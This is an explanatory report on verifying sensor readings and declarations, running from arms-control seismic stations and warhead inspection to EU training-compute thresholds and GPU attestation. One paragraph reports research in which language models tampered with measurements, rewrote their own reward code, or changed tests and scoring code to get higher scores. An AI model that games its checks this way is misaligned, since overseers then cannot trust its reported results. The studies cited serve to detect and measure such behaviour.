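Suppose the health inspector installs a small heater in refrigerator B and controls it remotely. The inspector divides the day into *n* intervals and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to turn the heater on. If the thermometer is in refrigerator B, its readings should rise slightly after each "on". A thermometer in refrigerator A would show nothing, and readings stored on Friday could not follow Monday's coin tosses. Someone who invented the readings without knowing the tosses would match all of them with probability

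P(match) = (1/2)^n

which is less than one in a million for twenty intervals. Unlike a nonce, this test shows that the reading itself is recent, and also that the sensor is exposed to the right surroundings.

The calculation assumes that the clinic can't tell when the heater is on. If it can, it only has to produce a false response in time. A refrigerator warms over minutes, so the clinic could put the probe in a small box and warm the box whenever the heater came on. The challenge therefore has to be either hidden from the prover or too fast for the prover to fake a response.

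In *PyCRA*, Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2015) added random pauses to active sensors, which emit a signal and measure its return. An attacker sending a false signal has to notice each pause and stop too, but no physical equipment reacts instantly, so any signal that arrives before the attacker stops reveals the attack. The researchers tested the method on magnetic sensors like those that measure wheel speed in cars, and on commercial RFID tags, the small radio tags in many access cards. They reported that it detected attacks and made the sensors more resilient to them.

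PyCRA only works if the sensor can detect the attacker's delay, so the sensor's electronics have to be fast compared with the attacker's. Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, showed that this condition can fail in practice. They applied PyCRA's check to a medical drop counter, which monitors an infusion, and bypassed it completely with cheap components. (Timed challenges to AI chips depend on a similar race between the prover and the clock.)

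Like most sensor defences, PyCRA assumes the attacker is an outsider. If the prover owns the sensor, the circuit that chooses the pauses must be outside the prover's control, since anyone who knows the pauses in advance can stop the false signal at the right moments. For the same reason, the inspector should toss the coin and keep the clinic away from the heater's switch.

An ordinary camera sends out no signal, so the challenge has to come from something else in the scene. *RollingEvidence* (2025) describes a system that uses a rapidly changing light as the challenge while a camera is recording. Most digital cameras read an image row by row, so the light leaves stripes across each frame. A verifier can check the stripes against the pattern of the light, which makes the video harder to edit or replace afterwards. Some face-recognition systems use a simpler challenge, prompting the user to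 perform a randomly chosen action. This defeats a printed photograph or an old video, but offers less protection against software that can generate the requested movement immediately.

### A real picture of a staged event

If actors stage a riot in a real street, everything in the picture was in front of the camera, unlike in a recapture. The measured depth matches the depth the picture implies, the location is correct, and the scene responds to any challenge. The picture is a genuine record of what happened in front of the lens, but it is not conclusive evidence of a riot. No test of the camera can detect the staging, because the deception concerns why the event happened.

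In Volkswagen's diesel emissions tests, ordinary instruments measured a staged scene. As the US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2015, the cars' software recognised official tests and ran the pollution controls fully only then. The exhaust really was cleaner during the test, and the testers' equipment measured it correctly. The equipment would also have passed a check with a known gas. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A better analyser in the test laboratory would not have exposed the deception, which began to come to light when researchers measured emissions during normal driving, at times and places the manufacturer had not prepared for.

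Sometimes an AI system could stage the very reading that developers train it on. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, studied the risk of a system manipulating several readings to appear to have achieved a goal when it had not. They built four text datasets in which several readings indicate whether some outcome occurred. The task is to separate real successes from tampering when every reading is positive. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell well short of perfect detection. Later work found language models tampering. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, although they had never trained it to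 do that. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that leading models had changed tests or scoring code to get higher scores in its evaluations. Adding more readings may help less here than adding a thermometer does in the clinic, because the training rewards the system for satisfying all of them at once.

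## How did nuclear arms control handle the same problem?

Nuclear inspectors often depend on sensors located in the country they are checking. In the late 1970s, while governments negotiated tighter limits on underground nuclear tests, Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, built an unattended seismic station for use inside another country. The country where the station stood (the host) would have unsupervised access to it for years. The country receiving the data (the monitor) might want to accuse the host of a test that never took place. Each therefore had reason to suspect the other of falsifying the record.

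### Two parties who expect deceit

Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) describes the station's safeguards. A circuit used a secret key to compute a short authentication word from each second of seismic data, and the station transmitted the word with the data. It did not encrypt the data, so the host could read everything and confirm that the station sent only seismic readings.

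A secret key of this kind protects the monitor better than the host. Anyone who can check an authentication word must have the key, so they can also compute a word for data that no seismometer recorded. A monitor could forge data showing an explosion, and the host would struggle to prove the forgery to other countries.

Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, assumed that both parties were deceitful. His solution links two or more private authentication channels. Each party contributes one channel and has to trust only that one. Nobody can forge a record undetected unless all the parties collude. No party can discredit the evidence alone, for instance by publishing its key and then claiming that anyone could have written the record. No data have to be kept secret from anyone, and the parties can convince an outside arbiter that the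 data are authentic.

Simmons assumed that a suitable system for collecting data already existed, and that the only way to deceive was to manipulate the data, for example by forging, modifying or resending them. Under those assumptions, his conclusion that "a complete technical solution is in hand" for the trustworthy verification of treaties is fair. His scheme lets two enemies agree that a record is unaltered, which is more than an ordinary signature achieves, but it does not help them agree on what caused the ground motion it recorded.

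All members of a worldwide treaty may want to check the data. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), another Sandia paper, recommends public-key signatures at all critical stations. With these, any member can verify a record without being able to forge one.

### Where the stations stood

Sandia's engineers put the authentication circuit down a borehole, close to the seismometers, which left very little unprotected wiring between them. The signing sensors that Saroiu and Wolman proposed about three decades later are similar in this respect. Sandia's circuit changed its keys periodically and destroyed them if someone tried to raise the assembly. A radiation shield prevented anyone from probing the circuit to read the keys.

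The borehole did not prevent deception further away. A country can weaken the seismic waves from a test by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, which specialists call decoupling. The seismometer would correctly record a weak tremor, and the signature on its data would be valid. According to the National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), people had cited decoupling for 50 years as one of the main obstacles to verifying a ban on underground tests, yet data on such explosions were sparse and mostly 25 to 50 years old.

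Sandia's answer was to use more stations. It estimated that a monitor would need stations 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart to verify a complete ban or a very low limit. In a country as large as the Soviet Union, that meant placing stations inside its borders. Closer stations can detect weaker waves, but the monitor must still identify what caused them, because small earthquakes and mining blasts can produce waves as strong as those from a muffled test.

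One theory predicted that explosions would be stronger than comparable earthquakes at high frequencies. Sandia's researchers compared an explosion at the Nevada Test Site with an earthquake of about the same magnitude, using a seismometer 180 kilometres from both. The two events were about 20 kilometres apart, so their waves took almost the same path. Above 20 cycles per second, only the earthquake's signal exceeded the background noise, which contradicted the theory. Other recordings from Nevada showed similar results, and in Scandinavia earthquakes and mining explosions looked nearly the same. The readings were genuine, but nobody knew how to use them to tell explosions from earthquakes reliably at those frequencies.

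The International Monitoring System, the network built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, combines signatures with physical checks. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), stations sign their data, and a switch on the locked equipment reports any intrusion. The data centre excludes data with invalid signatures from event detection. Analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network.

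The comparison works because a large seismic event reaches many stations, each at a time that depends on its distance and the rock in between. A host that faked a signal at its own station would have to explain why nobody else recorded it. The health inspector gains the same advantage by adding a thermometer that the clinic does not own. The comparison is weaker for small events, which may reach only one or two stations. Even with a good network, how much risk each country will accept depends on "political and military judgments", according to *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*.

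### Two senses of "authentication"

In Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, authentication means establishing who originated a message and that nobody has since altered, repeated or delayed it. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues were part of a US government task force on equipment for inspecting nuclear weapons material. Their *Authentication Procedures* (2001) defines authentication differently, as the process by which the monitor gains confidence that the reported information "accurately reflects the true state of the monitored item".

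The word "authentication" can cause confusion because US specialists and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, use it differently. In US usage, it concerns whether equipment gives correct results. The IAEA uses it for checking that data are valid, and calls the examination of equipment "vulnerability assessment". US specialists mostly use "vulnerability assessment" for the host country's own search for ways its secrets could leak. A detector with a faulty probe and a working signature could therefore pass authentication in the IAEA's sense but fail it in the US sense. C2PA's use of "authentic" for photographs is close to the IAEA's.

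### Information barriers

Weapons inspectors have a further difficulty, because an accurate measurement of a warhead can reveal its design. For example, the energies of its gamma rays show which isotopes it contains, so the host country will not let a foreign inspector see those readings.

An information barrier combines equipment and procedures to hide classified data and release only an agreed, unclassified result. The system inside may measure an attribute, such as the ratio of two isotopes, and compare it with an agreed limit, or it may compare the item's radiation with a template recorded from a known item. In either case, the inspector might see only a green or red light. The United States demonstrated a barrier with an attribute measurement system at Los Alamos in August 2000.

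An inspector who receives a full spectrum can look for missing peaks or impossible values, but a one-bit result, such as a green light, gives them nothing to examine. Kouzes and colleagues therefore want the inspector to know exactly how the system turns the hidden data into the result.

Both sides have to approve the equipment. The inspector authenticates it, and the host certifies it by checking that it is safe to operate and will not reveal secrets. These aims conflict because each side would like to be the last to examine the equipment alone. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination, with the inspector present, and stored it between uses. The host's secrets are safer if the host supplies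 the equipment, but the inspector then has to rule out a hidden function that produces false results.

### What inspectors do besides checking signatures

The most direct way to test a detector is to have it measure something already known. Kouzes and colleagues recommend using radioactive reference sources, much as a technician calibrates a thermometer at known temperatures. The inspector must also be able to trust the sources, so the inspector seals them, measures them independently and picks at random which to use. The machine must have no way to detect whether it is in open mode, in which inspectors may see the data, or closed mode, which it uses for secret items. Otherwise it could measure correctly only during tests, just as Volkswagen's cars controlled their emissions only when tested.

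Random selection of equipment makes tampering risky. Suppose the host builds ten identical detectors and secretly alters *k* of them. The inspector picks one to use and another to take home and dismantle. If dismantling always exposes tampering, the host succeeds only when the detector in use is altered and the one taken home is not:

P(success) = (k/10) × ((10 − k)/9)

The host does best by altering five units, which gives a 28% chance of success. If the inspector takes three home, the host does best by altering two, and the chance falls to about 13%. The inspector must make the choice and must be able to find tampering in a dismantled unit, which is one reason to keep the equipment simple.

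Kouzes and colleagues suggest disabling unused hardware and choosing an older processor over a more powerful one with unnecessary features. Both sides agree on the design and have complete documentation, including the software's source code. For mass-market software, Kouzes and colleagues mention a "blind buy", in which the seller presumably does not know what the copy is for. Kütt and Glaser took simplicity further in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019). They built a detector around a 1970s processor, whose designers are very unlikely to have hidden a function in it for deceiving warhead inspectors decades later.

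These checks are useless if someone can alter the detector after the inspector approves it. Seals show whether anyone has opened an enclosure, and cameras record the seals, so a cheater has to defeat both at once. Inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for the resulting assurance that the object in front of them is the one they examined before, in the same state.

Surveillance also has gaps. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the IAEA's standard film camera in the 1980s took a picture every 20 minutes for three months, so a person could come and go between frames. Its video replacement allowed intervals as short as one minute and authenticated the signal between the camera and the recorder. Seals have a mixed reputation among people who test them. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), an essay by professional vulnerability assessors, reports that they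 frequently find "security theater" (measures that look more secure than they are) in nuclear safeguards.

The procedures still work better in combination. Kouzes and colleagues expect each additional procedure to raise confidence, at increasing cost, but never to 100%. They also suggest that the monitor keep some of its methods secret, because a host who does not know every check has more reason to fear detection.

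### Testing a detector with random settings

A hash can show that a detector's main program is unchanged, but the result also depends on software libraries, firmware, settings and physical parts. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, propose a test of the whole system at once. It adapts fuzz testing, a technique that programmers have used since the late 1980s, in which they feed a program random inputs to find faults. The procedure has five steps:

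1. The inspector measures a radioactive source many times under a secret sequence of random settings and keeps the results as a baseline.
2. The host receives the detector for certification and may tamper with it.
3. Both sides use it to measure the warhead.
4. The host returns it immediately, without a chance to undo any tampering.
5. The inspector repeats the same sequence and compares the results with the baseline.

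Radioactive decay is random, so two measurements never match exactly, even on an untouched detector. The inspector needs a statistical test. Let p_ij be the number of gamma rays that the detector counted in energy channel *j* during measurement *i* of the baseline, and p′_ij the number in the repeat. For *J* channels, the difference is

D_i = (1/J) × Σ_j (p_ij − p′_ij)² / (p_ij + p′_ij)

If the two differ only by chance, D_i should be close to 1. Suppose tampering adds 10% to the counts. The expected value of the term for a channel that normally contains N counts then rises by roughly N/210. This is about 0.5 for 100 counts and about 5 for 1,000, so the same tampering is easier to detect in a longer measurement or with a stronger source.

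A 2024 preprint of the article describes the demonstration in detail. The researchers used a 1,024-channel sodium iodide detector and a caesium-137 source. They altered the detector's data in two ways and ran 100 comparisons for each. Any D_i above a fixed threshold triggered an alarm.

| What the tampering changed | Threshold | Untampered detector | Tampered detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added 10% to the counts during one particular hour | 2 | No alarms | 38 of 100 over the threshold |
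| Moved the total count towards an expected value | 4 | Nearly all below it; the first was anomalously high | 70 of 100 over the threshold |

Both kinds of tampering were easy to detect. But the high value from the untampered detector, which the researchers suspect came from starting it up, would have raised a false alarm against an honest host. They had already set the second threshold higher than the first to allow for changes in the surroundings, an adjustment they admit was somewhat ad hoc. They also collected both sequences in the same place within a few hours. Under a treaty, the detector might spend weeks in another country between the two, at different temperatures, which affect this type of detector.

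The test can find tampering only if the random settings trigger it. If each setting does so with probability *q*, then *n* independent settings all miss it with probability

P(miss) = (1 − q)^n

For the altered hour, the researchers drew times at random from a three-hour period, so *q* was about a third and a hundred settings were practically certain to trigger the alteration. A more selective alteration might take effect only when the detector registered weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. With a caesium source, *q* would then be zero, and repeating the test would never reveal the alteration. Vavrek and colleagues suggest using standard uranium or plutonium sources instead, though these are harder to work with. Information barriers are another problem because they typically release only one to six bits, which leaves little to compare. Vavrek and colleagues present the method as one of many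 tools for making cheating impractical or expensive, which seems about right.

### Comparing warheads without trusting the electronics

Glaser argues in *Hardware Security at the Limit* (2018) that any further cuts in nuclear arsenals will have to rely on robust verification. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a method he had already helped devise, which avoids the problem of hidden functions in electronics. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true, in this case that two warheads are the same, without revealing anything else.

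A beam of neutrons passes through a warhead to a set of detectors behind it. Each detector can be a tube of gel full of tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Anyone can count the bubbles, and the detector has no circuit or software to alter. But the pattern of counts would form a picture of the warhead, so the host adds bubbles before the measurement to cancel it out.

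Suppose a reference warhead would add T_i bubbles to detector *i* on average. The host loads the detector with an average of N − T_i, where N is a number that both sides know. If the inspected item adds X_i on average, the expected total is

N − T_i + X_i

When the item matches the reference, X_i equals T_i and every detector shows about N. The scatter around N doesn't reveal the design either, because the loaded and added counts are independent Poisson variables, so their sum is also Poisson, with a distribution that depends only on N. If someone has removed material, more neutrons get through, and some totals rise above N.

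The host could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets that should be identical, and the inspector decides at random which goes behind the reference and which behind the item. If the host has altered one set to match a fake, there is an even chance that the inspector will put it behind the reference, where the mismatch would show. The chance of escaping detection over *n* independent rounds is (1/2)^n, which is less than one in a thousand after ten rounds. Philippe and colleagues demonstrated the principle in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), using ordinary objects instead of warheads.

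Even a perfect match shows only that the two items are alike in whatever way the neutrons can detect, so two identical fakes would pass. The inspector therefore needs a reference warhead that is known to be real, which a comparison alone cannot establish. One option is to pick it at random from missiles on active duty, since a country that armed its missiles with fakes would weaken its own defence. The inspector would then have to keep it under seal until the comparison. The method removes the need to trust a computer, but the inspector must still rely on seals and custody to trust the reference warhead's history.

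### What carries over to computing

Suppose an AI developer and a verifier both have to accept a data centre's log. Under Simmons's scheme, each would contribute its own means of authentication, so neither could forge an entry alone. An ordinary attestation depends instead on the chip manufacturer's root of trust. That may be acceptable to a hospital, but less so to a country that sees the manufacturer's government as a rival.

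AI developers also have secrets to protect, such as their training data and model weights. They would probably insist on something like an information barrier, and the verifier would then have the same difficulty in checking a yes-or-no answer. Random selection should work well for AI chips, because manufacturers make them in large, nearly identical batches and a verifier could take a few away to examine. The advice to keep equipment simple is harder to follow, because an advanced AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors and nobody can train a leading model on processors from the 1970s. This is one reason people dispute whether rival states could ever trust the same chips.

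The greatest difference is that plutonium emits neutrons and gamma rays whatever its owner declares it to be, while a forbidden computation may have no such signature for inspectors to detect. The same chips can multiply the same sort of numbers to train a permitted model or a prohibited one, and the rule may depend on the purpose, the data or the total amount of work across several sites. There is also no equivalent of the reference warhead, because two legitimate training runs can differ in almost every detail.

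Plutonium also persists, so an inspector who doubts last year's figures can weigh the stock again, whereas a chip that finished a computation last year may carry no trace of it. In that respect, an undeclared computation is more like a secret nuclear test than a secret stockpile, except that seismometers in other countries can detect a large enough test. Nobody would repeat a nuclear test to check a country's declaration about it, but if a developer has kept the data and the program, someone else can rerun part of a computation to check what the developer declared.

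## What do developers declare about training runs, and who checks it?

When an AI developer declares a training run, the main figure is its training compute, the total arithmetic that went into the model. Regulators count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. New York's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

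### Why regulators count operations

Regulators use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a practical reason for this. Training compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. They can also estimate it in advance, because they have to reserve the chips before a large run begins.

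Compute is also practical for outside verifiers to monitor. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that large-scale training needs a lot of hardware, which is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the cooperation of relatively few companies.

The Commission admits that training compute is an imperfect proxy. In one of its examples, a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model that only transcribes speech. This exceeds 10^23 FLOP, the level that normally marks a general-purpose model, even though the model has one narrow use. The proxy can also miss capable models, since better training methods can produce the same abilities with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU's threshold for systemic risk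 is static, while the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months. The threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. The law lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and lets a developer argue that a model above it poses none.

### Two ways to estimate a run

One method starts from the model. For a large "dense" language model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, training compute is roughly

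C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (words or parts of words). Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, which brings the total to 6. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Repeated text counts each time, so a developer that trains on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times has used about 10 trillion.

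The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips and L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is the peak rate, the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. U is the utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips achieved. Utilisation is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

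Anyone who takes U from a log has to know which quantity was logged. Monitoring software often uses "GPU utilisation" for the share of time a chip was doing anything at all. A chip can be busy 98% of the time while performing only 40% of the operations it could. A signed record of the 98% would be genuine, but using it as U in the formula would more than double the estimate.

### One log, two answers

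Suppose a developer's log shows 8 million chip-hours on chips with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is about what the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100. At full speed, the chips would have performed

8,000,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 = 2.88 × 10^25 FLOP

The real total depends on utilisation. The last column gives the amount of text that would produce the same total under the first formula, for a dense model with 160 billion parameters.

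| Utilisation | Training compute | Above the EU threshold? | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | 12 trillion |
| 34.7% | 1.00 × 10^25 FLOP | On the line | 10.4 trillion |
| 30% | 0.86 × 10^25 FLOP | No | 9 trillion |

Utilization rates of 30% and 40% are both believable for a large run. Every chip could sign its hours, and the log could be unaltered and genuine, without showing whether the run falls above or below the compute threshold, because the same log is almost equally likely at either rate.

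Combining the formulas helps a little. If the developer also declares P and D, a verifier can work out the utilisation that the declaration implies:

U = (6 × P × D) / (N × L × H)

An implied utilisation of 5% or 95% would be a reason to question the declaration. But if a developer used 12 trillion tokens and declared 9 trillion, the implied utilisation would be 30%, which looks ordinary. The comparison can expose a careless declaration, but it still relies on the developer's own values for P and D.

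The Commission had to guess at utilisation too. For an image generator whose published description gave only the chip-hours used (200,000), it assumed a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%. That gives about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the level that marks a general-purpose model. At 45%, the total would have been just below it. The Commission was illustrating its method, not ruling on the model.

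The peak rate can be uncertain as well. Many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation the same at any precision. A verifier who knows the type of chip but not the number format could be wrong about the peak rate by a factor of two.

### Which operations count

Even a perfect counter in every chip would not give the figure the law requires, because that figure excludes some operations. The European Commission includes computation that contributes to the model's abilities, such as generating private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 is included. The Commission excludes safety tests, failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and training auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. It also excludes recalculating intermediate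 results that a chip has discarded to save memory, although a counter would register those operations.

In the example, a run at 40% utilisation needs about 6.9 million chip-hours to reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If 1.1 million of the 8 million chip-hours went into tests and failed experiments, the model would fall below the threshold. Metrologists would say that the measurand is the number of operations performed for certain purposes, not the total number. A chip has no obvious way to detect whether its user will keep the result.

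### What the Commission receives

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers can usually foresee this, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts. If the estimate is too low to require notification, the developer should keep tracking its use of compute in case the total rises.

The notification should contain the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer reached it. Developers may choose their method, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30% and document their assumptions. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

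A developer that assumed 35% utilisation would report 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and the margin would make that figure acceptable whether the true total was 0.86 × 10^25 or 1.15 × 10^25. An estimate just below the threshold could be acceptable even if the run had used nearly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. This margin seems reasonable for deciding which developers have to assess their models' risks, but it would be much too loose for a treaty limit that one side suspected the other of exceeding.

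### Who checks the figure

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require changes or a recall, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers that sign the EU's voluntary code keep records of each model's compute and energy use for at least ten years and show them to the AI Office on request.

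These powers give the Commission better access to a developer's own account of a run. An evaluation can show what a finished model does, but not how many operations went into training it. The Commission can also fine a developer that fails to notify it, but it would first have to find out about the model. It has few people to look for such models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff at 36.

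In April 2026, Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or the declarations complete. A 2023 US executive order had required reports from developers and from cloud companies with large clusters, but the government revoked it in January 2025.

Cloud companies could still provide a partial check. They already record their customers' chip-hours for billing, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which they would verify a developer's notification before granting access to large amounts of compute. Developers would find it harder to understate their chip-hours because a second company would hold the records. However, chip-hours alone would not show utilisation, and the check would not work for a developer that owns its data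 centres. Someone would also have to add up the chip-hours of customers that use several providers.

In the United States, most of the new duties come from individual states.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties and checks |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar, with 72 hours for incidents; a state office oversees developers |
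| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar, plus independent audits of compliance from 2028 |

A new research centre will support New York's office by evaluating advanced systems independently and helping to review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Neither task requires anyone to count a training run's operations again. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to record how they classify each model and the computing assumptions behind that classification. The law's strictest duties also depend on annual revenue above $500 million, which is easier to check because accountants already audit it.

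Illinois's audits are the strongest outside check in these state laws. An auditor checking whether a company follows its safety framework might ask for training logs but could do the job without them. In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, so it adds little to the state laws unless the companies choose to follow it.

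None of these regimes appears to require evidence from the hardware, such as a log signed by the chips. The nearest proposal is the US Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law.

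The Chip Security Act concerns where a chip is, not what it computes. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), applies to chips in foreign countries and calls for a way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them, so a training run in Texas would be outside its scope. The evidence doesn't necessarily have to come from the chip either. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the options as inspections, "company attestations" and location signals. A company attestation is presumably a statement by the company, without the cryptography that the term implies in trusted computing. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who supports the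 bill said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet them.

### Calls for verification in 2026

Politicians and AI companies asked for more outside scrutiny during the year. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and that companies and governments coordinate the pace of progress. The United States and China also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

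Most of these proposals concern dangerous abilities and safety incidents, but an open letter to EU leaders in November dealt with declarations more directly. Its signatories, who included several research groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including those about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

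Verification would matter more if governments moved from reporting thresholds to limits. A developer whose run is far above 10^25 FLOP has little reason to dispute a few percentage points of utilisation, because it has to assess its model's risks either way. Under an international limit, the same few points could decide whether a country had broken the agreement. Ansari notes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including meters inside chips that count operations, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use.

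## What does an attested chip prove about a training run?

Many of the chips that train AI models can already sign statements about themselves, though no law seems to require developers to hand those statements over. Nvidia introduced the feature, called confidential computing, with its Hopper generation of graphics processing units (GPUs), which includes the H100. It is meant for companies that run their work on someone else's computers and don't want the owner to see their data. A regulator's problem is different, because the prover is the company using the computers, which may also own them.

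### An attested job, step by step

Suppose a developer trains a small model on a server with one H100 and wants to show a verifier which software it used. Nvidia has published few details of how the GPU attests to its state. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the procedure together from patents, open-source code and their own experiments. In outline, the whole job goes like this:

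1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine. The software that manages virtual machines, called the hypervisor, can normally read everything inside them. Here the main processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. It also hashes the files that the virtual machine starts from, which gives the launch measurement, a kind of code measurement.
2. The GPU starts, and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. It combines a secret fused into the chip with hashes of some of that firmware to make an attestation key. A permanent device key, unique to the chip, signs a certificate for the attestation key.
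3. A checking program in the virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia. It uses its own copy of the top certificate, in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one, and asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked.
4. The GPU returns a signed report, which includes a nonce, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of some component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
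5. The checking program downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions of the firmware and driver, and compares them with the report. If everything matches, the user can put the GPU to work.
6. The virtual machine places the GPU's report in a spare field of the main processor's own report, and the processor signs the result. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that joins the two reports in this way.

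The main processor must also support confidential virtual machines. This requires an Intel processor with the TDX feature or an AMD processor with the SEV feature (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

If all the checks pass, the verifier can conclude that a real Nvidia GPU, with known firmware and in confidential mode, was working with a virtual machine that started from known files. The joined report does not record how many operations the GPU performed or how long it worked. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a GPU attestation also does not show where the machine is. The system that joins the reports accepts later attestations from a virtual machine only if they come from the same network address. This makes the virtual machine harder to move, but a network address does not identify the building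 it is in.

Training a leading model takes thousands of GPUs. Gu and colleagues had eight in their server but could attest only one at a time, because their system did not yet support more. Nvidia has since released a mode that puts eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them in one confidential virtual machine and attests them all. That mode leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the newer Blackwell generation encrypts these links. *C8s* (2026) describes a design for whole clusters, in which a service checks each server's combined report.

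Even a thousand valid reports would not show that the servers had worked on the same model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that a server's processor can detect its own connections but may have no information about how the whole cluster is wired.

### Workload certificates

Regulators want to know about the work, and the joined report covers only the software that was ready to do it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a hardware-backed workload certificate, a signed record of one particular job. They assume that every processor and AI chip in the cluster supports a secure start-up procedure that reveals tampering. The verifier can then be confident that approved system software is running underneath the developer's programs. That software does the following:

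1. It receives the developer's declaration with each job. In a fixed format, the developer states whether the job is training or inference (using a finished model to produce outputs), and where in memory the model's weights, the training data and any users' data will be.
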